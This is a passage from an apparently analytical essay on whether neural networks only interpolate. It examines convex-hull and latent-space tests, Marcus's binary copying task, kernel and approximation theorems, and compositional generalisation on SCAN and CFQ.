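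### Measuring the space inside small networks

Balestriero and colleagues anticipated the reply that interpolation happens inside the network, and found that test images mostly fall outside the hull there too. Bonnasse-Gahot answers that they measured in the wrong coordinates. For example, two neurons might each respond most strongly to a different position on a line. As the position moves from one training point to another, the pair of responses follows a curve. The responses to the positions in between therefore fall off the straight line joining the two training responses, and so outside their hull, even though the positions themselves are inside the hull of the training points.

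To recover the underlying line or surface in real networks, he trained several small image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some were multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next, and others were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. In each network, the last hidden layer, just before the ten output scores, had 128 units.

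He then froze the classifier and trained an autoencoder on those 128 numbers. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then tries to rebuild it. He tried narrow layers of 2, 4, 8 and 16 units. For each width, he replaced the original numbers with the rebuilt ones, ran the rest of the frozen classifier on them, and measured its accuracy on the test images. A layer with too few units loses information, which lowers accuracy, so his estimate of the intrinsic dimension is the smallest width that restores the original accuracy.

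Bonnasse-Gahot tested the method on artificial data with ten categories, whose centres he had placed in a flat subspace of known dimension. The method recovered that dimension, but a curved surface would have been a harder test.

On the real networks, 8 dimensions were enough to restore accuracy, and in some cases 4 were. The more accurate networks needed fewer dimensions, and CIFAR-10 seemed to need more than MNIST. In the spaces with 2, 4 and 8 dimensions, almost all test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images, so these networks interpolate by the definition Balestriero and colleagues use.

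This hull result is less informative than it looks. For Gaussian points in seven dimensions, fewer than a thousand training points are enough to give a new point an even chance of falling inside their hull, and Bonnasse-Gahot had tens of thousands. With that many points in so few dimensions, nearly every new point from the same source will fall inside, whatever the network has learned.

The low dimension is also partly a product of the task. The classifier picks the highest of ten scores, so its answer depends only on nine differences between scores. Each difference is a weighted sum of the 128 numbers plus a constant, so nine numbers are always enough to preserve every answer, even in an untrained network. An autoencoder might not find those nine, because it is trained to reconstruct the activity rather than the scores, but getting down to 8 is not very surprising. Getting down to 4 is more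 interesting, as is the finding that better networks need fewer dimensions.

His second finding is more useful. In 16 dimensions, only about half of the test images fell inside the hull, so he could compare them with the rest. He fitted a formula that uses an image's distance to the nearest training image, whether it is inside the hull, and the interaction of the two to predict whether the network classifies it correctly. Distance contributed most. Being inside the hull helped for multilayer perceptrons on MNIST, but not reliably for the other networks and distance measures. The link between distance and errors was stronger in the better networks.

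There are reasons to be careful with this result too. The comparison uses 16 dimensions although, by Bonnasse-Gahot's own check, the networks need 8 or fewer. One of his measures, the distance to the nearest training image *of the correct class*, is close to circular. The classifier computes its answer from the last hidden layer, so an image that it mistakes for another class will tend to sit among that class's training images and far from those of the correct class. The plain distance, which does not use the correct label, gave the same overall picture, except that the multilayer perceptrons on CIFAR-10 did not follow the pattern for some measures. He notes that these networks performed poorly anyway.

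The networks were also small by the standards of 2022, and he used only two datasets of small images. All the test images came from the same collections as the training images. The experiment therefore supports Chollet's explanation of why networks succeed on ordinary new images, but does not test his prediction that they fail on inputs far from the surface.

### Some space always works

Bonnasse-Gahot found a space in which his networks interpolate in the convex-hull sense, but such a space is very easy to find. Pick one random weight for each pixel, and replace every image by the weighted sum of its pixels. This places all the images on a single line. As with a single coordinate of the box, the chance that a new image from the same source lands between the smallest and largest of 50,000 training values is

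49,999/50,001, or about 99.996%.

So on almost any such line, practically every new image counts as interpolation. We learn nothing about the network from this, because the calculation doesn't use the network. The figure is the same for a network with shuffled labels, a network with random weights, and a lookup table. Even an all-black image, which contains no digit, counts as interpolation on nearly every random line, because its weighted sum is zero and zero falls between the extremes of the training images.

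If the space can be chosen using the network's answers, one dimension is enough to make every new image count as interpolation, including those the network got wrong. Each image can be placed on a line at the digit the network gave as its answer, from 0 to 9, so no new image falls outside that range. This space would pass Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check, because each image's position on the line gives the network's answer.

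The claim that the network interpolates in some space is therefore compatible with almost any result. It is true whether the network classifies the new images well or badly, and it would have been true even if Bonnasse-Gahot's autoencoder had failed.

In *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021) call the space where interpolation supposedly happens "an imaginary feature space" and write that there is no evidence that it exists. They cite Yousefzadeh's earlier result for the 64 numbers in a ResNet's last hidden layer, and a result for features from wavelets, a standard method for describing an image at several scales. In both cases, the test images were well outside the hull. They add that high dimension is a poor explanation in a space of only 64 dimensions with 50,000 training images, though section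 2's figures for Gaussian points suggest that 64 dimensions are enough to put nearly every new point outside.

They also compare the output layer to a dartboard whose regions are drawn in advance. The region where a dart lands determines the answer, but that is not evidence of interpolation. The same could be said of the line from 0 to 9.

Defenders can answer that Yousefzadeh and Mollick tested the raw 64 numbers, whereas Bonnasse-Gahot's two-neuron example places the interpolation on a curved surface within them. His autoencoder, published a year later, is at least a concrete candidate for the space they called imaginary, although he used different and smaller networks. The random line shows that there are spaces in which new images fall inside the hull. The stronger objection is that there are far too many of them, so the defender has to say why one of them matters.

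One of Yousefzadeh and Mollick's own results helps the defenders. When they moved each CIFAR-10 test image to the closest point of the training hull in pixel space, a trained network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%. The network did far worse on these images, which count as interpolation in the convex-hull sense, than on the originals, which were all extrapolation. This would be expected if the network follows a surface of natural images, because a point of the hull is a mixture of several photographs and need not lie on that surface. But the mixtures may simply be hard to recognise, since Yousefzadeh and Mollick report that people would struggle with most of them too.

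### Choosing the space before the test

The claim "in this space, which we fix before the test, errors become more common as inputs get farther from the training data" can fail. It does fail for pixel space in at least one well-known case, where people alter an image so slightly that it barely moves in that space, yet a network misclassifies it. *Over-parameterization* (Yousefzadeh, 2022), a short work in progress, reports that such adversarial inputs are recognisably close to the boundaries between categories in a network's 64-dimensional feature space, but that closeness to boundaries in pixel space does not help detect them. It also reports that two images can be close in one space and far apart in the other.

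Bonnasse-Gahot's procedure nearly meets the condition. He trained the autoencoder only on training images, and it had no access to the classifier's errors. He did use test-image accuracy to judge how many dimensions were enough, so the test images somewhat influenced the estimate, though not through their distances. The pattern also failed in one of his own cases, which shows that his claim could fail.

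More recent work shows how much the choice of space matters. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a network to compute sin(*x*) from examples with *x* between −π and π, and tested it between π and 3π. Its error was 0.3% in the training range and 155.9% beyond it. When they gave an identical network the pair (sin *x*, cos *x*) instead of *x*, its error was 0.3% in both ranges.

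The second network succeeded because the new coordinates put *x* and *x* + 2π at the same point. Every test input then coincides with an input from the training range, so extrapolation along the number line becomes interpolation on a circle. The success is unimpressive, since the answer is now one of the inputs. The example is useful because only the coordinates changed, and the two networks did equally well in the training range.

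Using these coordinates means assuming that the function repeats. Aguilar and colleagues compared the sine with a polynomial that stays within about 1% of it from −π to π and then diverges sharply. If the polynomial is the true function, the network with circular coordinates has an error of 99.8% beyond the training range.

Nor can the training data always settle which bet is right. Suppose two candidate functions differ by a typical amount ε in the training range, and each of *n* examples carries random noise of size σ. Aguilar and colleagues prove that for any method of choosing between the two, there is at least one of them for which it is right with probability no greater than

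Φ(√*n* × ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. With 100 examples, a difference of 0.01 and noise of 0.2, this comes to about 60%, when tossing a coin would give 50%. Data from just beyond the training range can break the tie. A defender who says that a network interpolates on "the" learned surface is therefore assuming something about unseen inputs that a good fit in the training range may not support.

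Aguilar and colleagues also report a case where the test inputs stayed outside the training range even in the right coordinates. Models had to learn *x*² from values of *x* between 1 and 2, then predict it between 2 and 10. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, but the test range becomes 0.69 to 2.30, still outside the training range of 0 to 0.69. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on tables of data, had an error of 85.4% in these coordinates, compared with 0.1% on the sine with circular coordinates. An ordinary straight-line fit to the logarithms had an error of 3.2%. The prediction that models fail outside the training range in logarithmic coordinates would therefore have held for TabPFN but not for the straight line.

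People chose the coordinates in these experiments. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) instead uses a space derived from the network by a fixed rule. An input's tangent features record how much the network's output on it would change if each weight moved slightly, and two inputs are similar if the same weights affect the output on both in the same way. When a network was trained on the digits 0 to 4, those five classes formed separate clusters in tangent space, while the unseen digits 5 to 9 stayed mixed together. Even the 7s, which look like 1s, formed no cluster of their own.

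The mixing is weak evidence of a failure to extrapolate, since nobody had trained the network to tell a 5 from an 8. The same work reports that accuracy is higher when training and test data are more similar in tangent space. This is a better test because the relation could have been absent. A researcher can compute the similarities only after training, but doesn't need test labels, and so can predict which test data the network should do worst on before checking its answers.

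## What must the claim state before a result could refute it?

In the 1930s the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that it rules out some possible observation. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan would refute it. Popper later complained that followers of Freud and of Alfred Adler could explain a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it as easily as a man who dies trying to save one. If a theory would have fitted either event, the one that happened is no evidence for it.

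"Deep networks merely interpolate" can end up in the same position. In *Extrapolation in NLP*, Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) report a reply that Thomas Dietterich made to Marcus on Twitter. Dietterich argued that no method extrapolates, because whatever looks like extrapolation from X to Y is interpolation in a representation where X and Y look the same. He meant this as a rebuttal, but on his view no success could refute the slogan, and it would also be true of people. By his standard, even Edmond Halley was interpolating when he used Newton's law of gravity in 1705 to predict the return of a comet with a 75-year orbital period, twice as long as any that Newton knew. Mitchell and colleagues give this prediction as an example of real extrapolation.

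A claim that avoids this problem still can't be tested on its own. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a hypothesis yields predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point in 1951. For example, astronomers can use Newton's theory to predict the path of Uranus only if they also assume which bodies are pulling on it. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they blamed that assumption, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations put it. When Mercury strayed, they again blamed an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan, but Vulcan does not exist and the error was in Newton's theory. Blaming an unseen planet was reasonable both times because it led to a new prediction that observers could check, which the philosopher Imre Lakatos later made his standard for revising theories.

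Claims about networks also depend on auxiliary assumptions. A defender can blame a network's failure on bad training, and a critic can attribute its success to test inputs that were not really new. Marcus's oldest example is small enough to check such assumptions by hand.

### Copying even numbers

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, asks what output should go with 7, given the pairs 2–2, 4–4, 6–6 and 8–8. Most people would say 7. A rule that copies even numbers and subtracts 1 from odd ones also fits the four pairs, but it gives 6. He argues that the networks then popular in psychology would not learn the rule people prefer, although they could represent it.

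The networks in this task receive numbers in binary, with one input unit and one output unit per digit. They train on even numbers, which all end in 0 in binary, and the test is to copy odd numbers, which end in 1. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, gives typical results for four-digit numbers, after training on examples such as 0010 and 1010:

| Input | Kind of number | Typical output |
|---|---|---|
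| 0110 (6) | even, withheld from training | 0110 (6) |
| 1100 (12) | even, withheld from training | 1100 (12) |
| 1110 (14) | even, withheld from training | 1110 (14) |
| 0011 (3) | odd | 0010 (2) |
| 1001 (9) | odd | 1000 (8) |
| 1111 (15) | odd | 1110 (14) |

The network has learned the rule that subtracts 1 from odd numbers. (Marcus also lists 1110 as the output for 1101, probably a misprint for 1100.)

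The reason is easiest to see in a network with five digits and no hidden layer. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs,

*y*_k = *w*_k1 *x*₁ + … + *w*_k5 *x*₅.

If *t*_k is the correct digit, gradient descent changes the weight *w*_kj by an amount proportional to

(*y*_k − *t*_k) × *x*_j.

The last input *x*₅ is 0 in every training example, so the weights that multiply it never change from their random starting values. The last output should also be 0 in every training example, so training pushes the weights from the other four inputs to that output towards 0. When the network then receives an odd number, its last output is about *w*₅₅, the unchanged weight from the last input, which is usually too small to count as a 1. With a hidden layer the sums are more complicated, but the weights leaving the last input still never change, and training still pushes the last output towards 0.

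Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, repeated the experiment with networks of this kind, using the numbers 0 to 31 and 100 random starts. The networks copied all the even numbers but only 12% of the odd ones. The 12% must be luck, since training never changed the weights that determine the last digit.

### Networks that copy the odd numbers

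Mitchell and Bowers also trained a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every digit position. In the simplest network of this kind, a single weight *w* multiplies every digit. Training on the first four digits pushes *w* to 1, so the network copies the fifth digit correctly even though that digit was never 1 in training. Their convolutional network copied all the odd numbers. It did better than the ordinary network because it could represent fewer functions.

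Mitchell and colleagues had found three other solutions. One was to swap the codes, representing the digit 1 as 0 and the digit 0 as 1. The last input is then 1 throughout training, so its weights do change. In these codes, 14 is 10001, 30 is 00001 and 15 is 10000, so the code for 15 is the code for 14 minus the code for 30. The network's outputs are weighted sums, so its output for 15 must be its output for 14 minus its output for 30, which is the correct answer. Mitchell and colleagues call this a "cheap hack" because it would not work if more than one digit stayed constant in training. It also requires a network without constant terms, like theirs.

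They also tried requiring the columns of the weight matrix to be perpendicular and of length 1. If the first four columns copy the first four digits, the fifth must have 1 or −1 in the last place and 0 elsewhere, and taking the absolute value of the output removes the sign.

The remaining solution converts the digits into one ordinary number and fits a straight line to the even numbers. The line extends to numbers of any size, but Mitchell and colleagues admit that this avoids the original difficulty.

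Marcus himself had already made the point that the encoding matters. In "Relations between Variables", a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2003) explains that a simple linear network with one input unit for the whole number can only learn rules of the form *f*(*x*) = *mx* + *b*, so it generalises copying to every number but cannot learn arbitrary pairings, such as the phone number at each position in a phone book. He rejects the simple claim that multilayer perceptrons cannot represent rules. The even-number prediction is about networks with one unit per digit, the usual codes and separate weights for each position.

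It is harder to say whether the convolutional result refutes Marcus's 1998 claim. He claimed that feedforward networks cannot generalise outside the training space, and defined them as networks in which activation flows in one direction. A convolutional network fits that definition, and Mitchell and Bowers note that the design dates from 1980. But Marcus was writing about the models then used in psychology, and his argument assumed that networks learn their weights independently. A defender can also argue that the researchers built the answer into the network by choosing which weights to share. According to Mitchell and Bowers, Marcus includes the ability to recognise things regardless of position in the machinery he thinks human-like systems need from the start. But a critic who makes an exception for convolutional networks on these grounds has given up the claim about networks in general.

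### Which inputs count as new?

The convex-hull test cannot distinguish the numbers the ordinary network copies from those it gets wrong. A list of five binary digits is a corner of a five-dimensional cube, and no corner is a weighted average of other corners. For an average to equal 1 in some position, every list with a positive weight must have a 1 there, and the same holds for 0, so only the corner itself can have any weight. Balestriero and colleagues use the same fact about cubes in their experiment on two-dimensional plots. All withheld even numbers and all odd numbers are therefore extrapolation in the convex-hull sense.

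The distance to the nearest training example does not separate them either. Both 0110 and 0011 differ from the training example 0010 in one digit, but the network copies only the first.

The box test does better. The withheld even numbers are inside the box as long as each earlier digit takes both values in training, and the odd numbers are outside it because the last digit never varies. But after the codes are swapped, the network copies the odd numbers correctly even though they are still outside the box.

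For a network with no hidden layer and no constant terms, the right question is whether the new input is a weighted sum of training inputs, with negative weights allowed. If it is, a network that copies the training inputs exactly must copy the new input too. Under the usual encoding, no weighted sum of the even numbers' codes ends in 1, but under the swapped encoding, every odd number's code is such a sum. This measure depends on the network's design and the encoding but not on the network's answers, so a researcher can apply it before testing the network. It also makes sense of a remark by Mitchell and colleagues that the odd numbers lie at right angles to the space of the even ones. They think this kind of novelty is common in machine learning because training data often varies in only some of the directions in which new data can vary.

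### The universal approximation theorem

People often cite true theorems to support the slogan, but a theorem can support it only by ruling out some behaviour that the slogan also rules out. The universal approximation theorem rules out only the existence of a continuous function on a bounded region that networks with one hidden layer cannot approximate to some desired accuracy, however large they are. Marcus pointed out in 1998 that the theorem does not show that a particular network of fixed size can approximate a given function, or that training would find the right weights.

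In the copying task, a network can implement either rule. A network with no hidden layer copies every number if the weight from each input to the matching output is 1 and all other weights are 0. Changing the last of those 1s to 0 makes the network subtract 1 from every odd number and still copy the even ones. Both networks fit the training data exactly, so we cannot predict which one training will produce from a theorem about which networks exist.

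The theorem also covers only a bounded region, so it does not show that networks fail outside it. Two ReLUs, the most common type of hidden unit, can compute max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*), which equals *x* for every number, inside or outside the region.

Whether training finds such a solution is a separate question that an experiment can answer. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) describes networks trained to reproduce single numbers between −5 and 5, then tested between −20 and 20, with results averaged over 100 models. All the nonlinear networks failed outside the training range, although many could have represented the copying function. Networks with more nonlinear units failed more severely. A critic needs this sort of prediction, which does not follow from the theorem.

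### Domingos's kernel theorem

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos proved a theorem that seems closer to the slogan. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, compares networks with kernel machines, a method that he says "simply memorizes the data". A kernel machine stores training examples and predicts from a weighted sum of their similarities to the new input. The function that measures similarity is the kernel. In the limit of very small training steps, the trained network's output is

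*y*(*x*) = *a*₁*K*(*x*, *x*₁) + … + *a*_m*K*(*x*, *x*_m) + *b*,

where *x*₁ to *x*_m are the training inputs and *b* is the output of the network before training. The kernel is

*K*(*x*, *x*′) = ∫ ∇*y*(*x*) · ∇*y*(*x*′) d*t*.

Here ∇*y*(*x*) is the list of *x*'s tangent features, as in the experiment on unseen digits, and the integral adds up the products over all of training. Two inputs are similar if the same weights affect the network's output on both.

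The proof follows the weights through training, where in each small step every training example pushes them in the direction that reduces its own error. That push changes the output for *x* by the product of two factors: how strongly the error on the training example depends on its output, and how similar the example is to *x* at that moment. Adding up these changes over all examples and steps gives the total change in the output. To write the result as a kernel machine, Domingos averages the first factor over training, weighting each moment by the similarity to *x*. The coefficients *a*₁ to *a*_m therefore depend on *x*, as he acknowledges in a remark after the proof. The term *b* also depends on *x*.

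In an ordinary kernel machine the coefficients are fixed numbers, which limits the functions that it can produce with a given kernel. If the coefficients can vary with *x*, the limit disappears. For any function *f*, one can set

*a*₁(*x*) = (*f*(*x*) − *b*(*x*)) / *K*(*x*, *x*₁)

and every other coefficient to zero, and the formula reproduces *f* wherever *K*(*x*, *x*₁) is not zero. The form of the equation therefore excludes almost nothing. What gives the theorem content is that it derives the coefficients from the training history, but this content is a way of accounting for how training changed the output, whether the answer is right or wrong. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, also find the dependence on *x* hard to interpret.

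Later work removes this objection for classifiers. In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) derive an exact formula for training steps of ordinary size, with coefficients that do not depend on *x*. The formula requires the untrained network to give the same output for every input, which they ensure by starting the last layer's weights at zero. The loss must also change at a constant rate as the output changes, which is true of the standard classification loss if the output is the logarithm of the predicted probability.

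But even a proper kernel machine can extrapolate. For a linear model, the path kernel is the sum of the products of the two inputs' coordinates, which grows with distance. A straight-line fit is therefore a kernel machine, and it continues far beyond its data. Domingos argues that his theorem helps explain why networks can quickly get worse away from the training examples, as kernel methods do in high dimensions. That argument needs a kernel that shrinks with distance in the input space, and he gives an example where his does not. It can give the peaks of a sine wave a high similarity however far apart they are. In a small example, Bell and colleagues found that their kernel gave confident predictions far from any training point.

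In the copying task, too, the formula holds for both networks, although only the one with a shared weight copies odd numbers. Without shared weights, the kernel for the last output is proportional to the dot product of the two inputs. That product is zero for 00001 and any even number, and the training examples are all even, so training doesn't change the last output for 00001. With one shared weight, the kernel links the last digit of 00001 to the first digit of 10000, so the network learns to copy the last digit from examples like 10000.

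Courtois and colleagues saw both outcomes in a harder task. A network had to decide whether the middle cell in a row of 64 lay between two marked cells. They trained it by plain gradient descent on 1,024 examples, and it was right on all 2,016 possible rows. With more than two marks, networks lost precision outside the training set. Another network learned to fill in outlined shapes almost perfectly but failed on much more complicated ones, in one case producing an answer with an overlap score of only 51% with the correct shape. Courtois and colleagues say that such failures seem to confirm Domingos's view that networks simply interpolate between known data. But his formula would have held even if the networks had succeeded, and the shape-filling network was trained with a more elaborate method that his proof does not cover.

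### What to settle before the test

Someone testing the claim first has to know the training data. A chatbot that correctly copies the odd number 1111 is no evidence against Marcus, because its training text is full of odd numbers. The claim also has to specify the network's design, the encoding and a measure of novelty that doesn't use the network's answers.

The claim must also state how large the failure should be. If it predicts only that a network "performs worse on new inputs", a fall from 100% to 99% would count in the critic's favor, and almost any network does slightly worse on something. Marcus's example is better because the mechanism predicts the network's typical mistake, which is to get the last digit wrong and give 14 for 15.

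Copying odd numbers might also be hard for some reason other than novelty, so the test needs a control task of equal difficulty. Mitchell and Bowers trained on all sixteen even numbers, so they had none left to use as a control. A good control would train the same network on sixteen numbers, both even and odd, that include 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, then test it on the other sixteen. The task and the number of examples would be the same, but every digit would vary in training. A linear network can fit those six numbers only by copying exactly, so the control should succeed.

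A result that fits the claim is weak evidence if a rival explanation predicts the same result. For example, two explanations account for why an ordinary network trained on even numbers fails on odd ones. The first is that networks fail on inputs outside the training distribution. The second is that this network fails because training never changes the weights it needs. The two explanations make different predictions for networks with shared weights or swapped codes. Odd numbers are still outside the training distribution, so the first explanation predicts failure, but training now changes the needed weights, so the second predicts success. The networks succeeded in both cases, which favours the second explanation.

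Finally, the critic has to say which result would refute the claim and which excuses are ruled out. For the copying task, the claim could read: "A linear network with separate weights for each digit, trained in the usual codes until it copies all sixteen even numbers, will copy at most a quarter of the odd numbers. The same network trained on the mixed set will copy at least 95% of the numbers it has not seen." A success rate of 60% on the odd numbers would refute this. So would a score below 95% after training on the mixed set, because the missing digit would then not be what makes the task hard. The critic could not blame poor training, because the claim already requires a perfect score on the even numbers. Mitchell and Bowers' figure of 12% is consistent with the claim's first sentence. Without the words "with separate weights for each digit", their convolutional network would already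 have refuted it.

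## Do networks fail on new combinations of familiar parts?

In the copying task, the training data never had a 1 in the last digit. Tests of compositional novelty instead combine familiar parts in ways that did not occur in training. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks cannot handle such combinations systematically. Anyone who understands "Anna saw Ben" also understands "Ben saw Anna", but a network might learn one without the other.

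If networks only interpolate, they should fail on combinations of familiar parts that the training data did not cover. This prediction is false if every new combination counts, because most sentences occur only once even in a very large collection of text, yet translation networks regularly handle new ones. A critic therefore has to say how new a combination must be before networks should fail on it.

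### SCAN and the word "jump"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested the prediction with SCAN, a small artificial language of commands. A network has to translate a command such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into a series of actions, here LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. The language has 34 basic phrases, such as "walk", "turn left" and "jump around right". Each can stand alone or take "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102 phrases. A command is either one of these phrases or two of them joined by "and" or "after", which gives 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands.

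Lake and Baroni trained 180 designs of recurrent network, a type that reads a sentence one word at a time, and varied which commands they withheld for testing. When they withheld a random fifth, the best design translated 99.8% of the new commands correctly, so these networks did handle new combinations. But the combinations were only mildly new, because the network just had to join two phrases it had already seen in other commands. Even a training set of 2% of the commands, about 418, contains each of the 102 phrases about eight times on average. When trained on 2% of the commands, the network translated about 54% of the rest correctly, and when trained on 4%, about 93%.

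In another split, the networks trained on every command that requires up to 22 actions and were tested on the 3,920 longer ones. The best design on this split got 20.8% right, while the design that did best overall succeeded almost only on the shortest of these commands. When the researchers prevented the networks from ending a sequence too early, the best score rose to 60.2%, so ending too early accounted for some of the errors.

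This split changes more than length, however. "Jump around right" takes eight actions, four turns and four jumps, so "jump around right thrice" takes 24 and never appears in training. The same goes for seven similar phrases. A count of the commands that contain at least one of the eight gives

8 + 2 × (102² − 94²) = 3,144,

or 80% of the test set. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) gives the same share. A network could fail most of this test because it never saw "around" together with "thrice", even if length in itself were no problem.

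The third split is the closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. In training, the networks saw "jump" only on its own, along with every command that doesn't contain it. They then had to translate the 7,706 longer commands that do, such as "jump twice", and the best design got 1.2% right. When Lake and Baroni withheld longer commands with "turn left" in the same way, the best design got 90.3%, probably because the action LTURN also appears in the translations of "walk left" and many other commands. The networks had therefore seen LTURN in context, while they had seen JUMP only on its own.

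Even the success with "turn left" had odd exceptions. One network translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but not "jump right and turn left". Anyone who understood the words would get both right, so this is evidence that the network had not learned the rule.

Lake and Baroni concede that the "jump" split may be too hard, because nothing in the training data shows that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking, which an English speaker knows in advance. So they added some longer commands with "jump" to the training set. Adding 8 raised accuracy on the remaining ones to 38.3%, adding 16 raised it to 77.8%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. Those 32 are about 0.4% of the commands with "jump", far from the dense coverage that Chollet says networks need. A defender of the latent-space sense could reply that the 32 examples put "jump" next to "walk" and "run" on the learned surface,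 where thousands of examples with those verbs supply the coverage. That may be right, but it makes the prediction much weaker, because a few examples would then turn extrapolation into interpolation for thousands of commands.

*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up study using SCAN, also reports considerable generalisation by recurrent networks. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation.

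### Measuring how new a combination is

SCAN's splits rest on guesses about which combinations are hard. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) replaced these guesses with a numerical measure in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*. They built CFQ, a dataset of 239,357 questions about films, people and companies. A network must translate each question into a database query. A program generated every question from 443 rules and recorded which rules it used and how it combined them.

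The rules are the atoms, and the ways of combining them are the compounds. For example, suppose that training contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test contains "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". The atoms are the same, but the compounds differ. Keysers and colleagues compare the training and test sets with the Chernoff coefficient,

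*C*_α(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ_k *p*_k^α × *q*_k^(1−α),

where *p*_k and *q*_k are the shares of item *k* in the training and test sets. The divergence is 1 − *C*_α. It is 0 if the shares are identical, and 1 if the two sets have nothing in common. They set α to 0.5 for atoms and to 0.1 for compounds, because for a compound it matters more whether it occurred in training than how often.

Suppose two compounds each make up half of the test set. If one of them makes up only 1% of the training set, the divergence with α = 0.1 is 0.13. If it is absent from training, the divergence is 0.46. With α = 0.5, the two figures would be 0.23 and 0.29, so the measure would hardly distinguish a rare compound from a missing one.

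A search algorithm then divides the questions so that the compound divergence is as large as possible while the atom divergence is at most 0.02. On CFQ this gives compound divergences of about 0.7. Keysers and colleagues trained a recurrent network and two versions of the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, from scratch. The networks got between 97.4% and 98.5% of the test questions right on random splits and between 14.9% and 18.9% on the splits with maximum compound divergence, although the training set had about 96,000 questions in both cases.

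Between these extremes, accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. Compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy (R²), while differences in length between training and test examples explained only 11% to 22%. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that the relation also holds for architectures designed for composition.

This is the best evidence for the prediction so far. The researchers can compute the divergence before they train anything, and the random splits are a control with the same rules and amount of data. But the measure describes a whole test set, so it can't predict which questions a network will get wrong. It also requires the rules that generated the data, which nobody has for ordinary text.

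### Prompting a pretrained model

Three years later, large language models did far better on both benchmarks. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used Codex, an OpenAI model pretrained on text and code. Without training it on SCAN, they put a few worked examples in the prompt and had the model break each command into easier ones. For instance, it would split "look around right thrice and walk twice" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". The model then translated these in order, with its earlier answers included in the prompt.

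With least-to-most prompting, Codex got 99.7% of SCAN's length split right, given 14 worked translations and 8 worked decompositions. It made 13 errors on that test set, mostly by reading "after" as "and" or miscounting "twice" and "thrice". Zhou and colleagues report the same success rate on all the other splits. With the same 14 translations but no decomposition, Codex got 16.2% on the length split.

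The strict version of the prediction, that no network can handle these combinations, is therefore false. But Zhou and colleagues helped the model by choosing the 14 examples to cover the meaning of every SCAN command and by showing in the prompt how to take a command apart. That leaves the model with short steps, each much like one in the prompt. Critics could call each step interpolation, but the recurrent networks failed at chaining the steps correctly for up to 48 actions.

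*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to CFQ. For each question, a program picked 4 to 35 examples that matched the question's parts from a pool of 1,000 training questions. Codex averaged 95.0% on the three splits with maximum compound divergence. T5-3B, a pretrained transformer that other researchers had trained on the full CFQ training set, averaged 49.5%, and smaller versions of T5 did worse. When those researchers rewrote the queries in a simpler form, T5-3B rose to 83.9%. The questions were as new as before, so the format of the answers accounted for much of the failure. The swapped codes in the copying task had a similar effect.

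The decomposition also mattered less for CFQ than for SCAN. On a sample of 500 questions from one of the splits, Codex scored 94.4% with the decomposition and 80.8% with plain examples and a vote over 16 answers. The networks that Keysers and colleagues trained from scratch scored between 29% and 37% on the same split. Most of the improvement over those networks thus came from using a large pretrained model with a few relevant examples.

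Pretraining may have taught Codex to compose, or the training data may have contained the combinations that CFQ withholds. The data may even have included the test questions themselves, a problem called contamination, because Google had published CFQ on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and Codex learned from public code. Drozdov and colleagues reply that a model that had memorised the test questions would not have needed decomposition, and that the intermediate questions are certain to be new. The first point is only moderately strong, because plain examples already gave 80.8% without decomposition. But Drozdov and colleagues also replaced the database's identifiers with readable names, so a model could not have scored by reciting the published queries unchanged.

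Even without copies of the test questions in its training data, Codex had probably seen many database queries with the same structures. The compound divergence of 0.7 compares the CFQ test set with the CFQ training set, so it doesn't measure how new a question is to a model that also trained on much of the public internet. To apply the prediction to such a model, researchers would have to compare the test with everything the model trained on. Until they do, a critic can explain any success by saying that the training data must have contained the combination.

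Contamination could explain why a pretrained model succeeds on a combination, but not why it fails. In this respect, failures of large models are better evidence for the critic's claim than successes are against it.

### Training networks to combine

Researchers can also avoid the problem by controlling everything a network sees. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, did this with a small transformer of about 1.4 million weights and a language of invented words. In one version, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" means a green circle, and "fep" means "three times", so "dax fep" means three red circles. "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it.

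Lake and Baroni trained a network on 100,000 short tasks, called episodes. Each episode used its own randomly generated language and included a few worked examples and some new phrases to translate. They then froze the weights and tested the network on a language that was not in its training. They gave 25 people the same task, with 14 examples and 10 new phrases.

People gave the expected answer 80.7% of the time. The network gave it 82.4% of the time when the researchers sampled its answers at random, and 100% when they took its most likely answer. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating every word into exactly one circle. Lake and Baroni had put human-like errors into the training answers at roughly the human rate, which makes the similarity less surprising.

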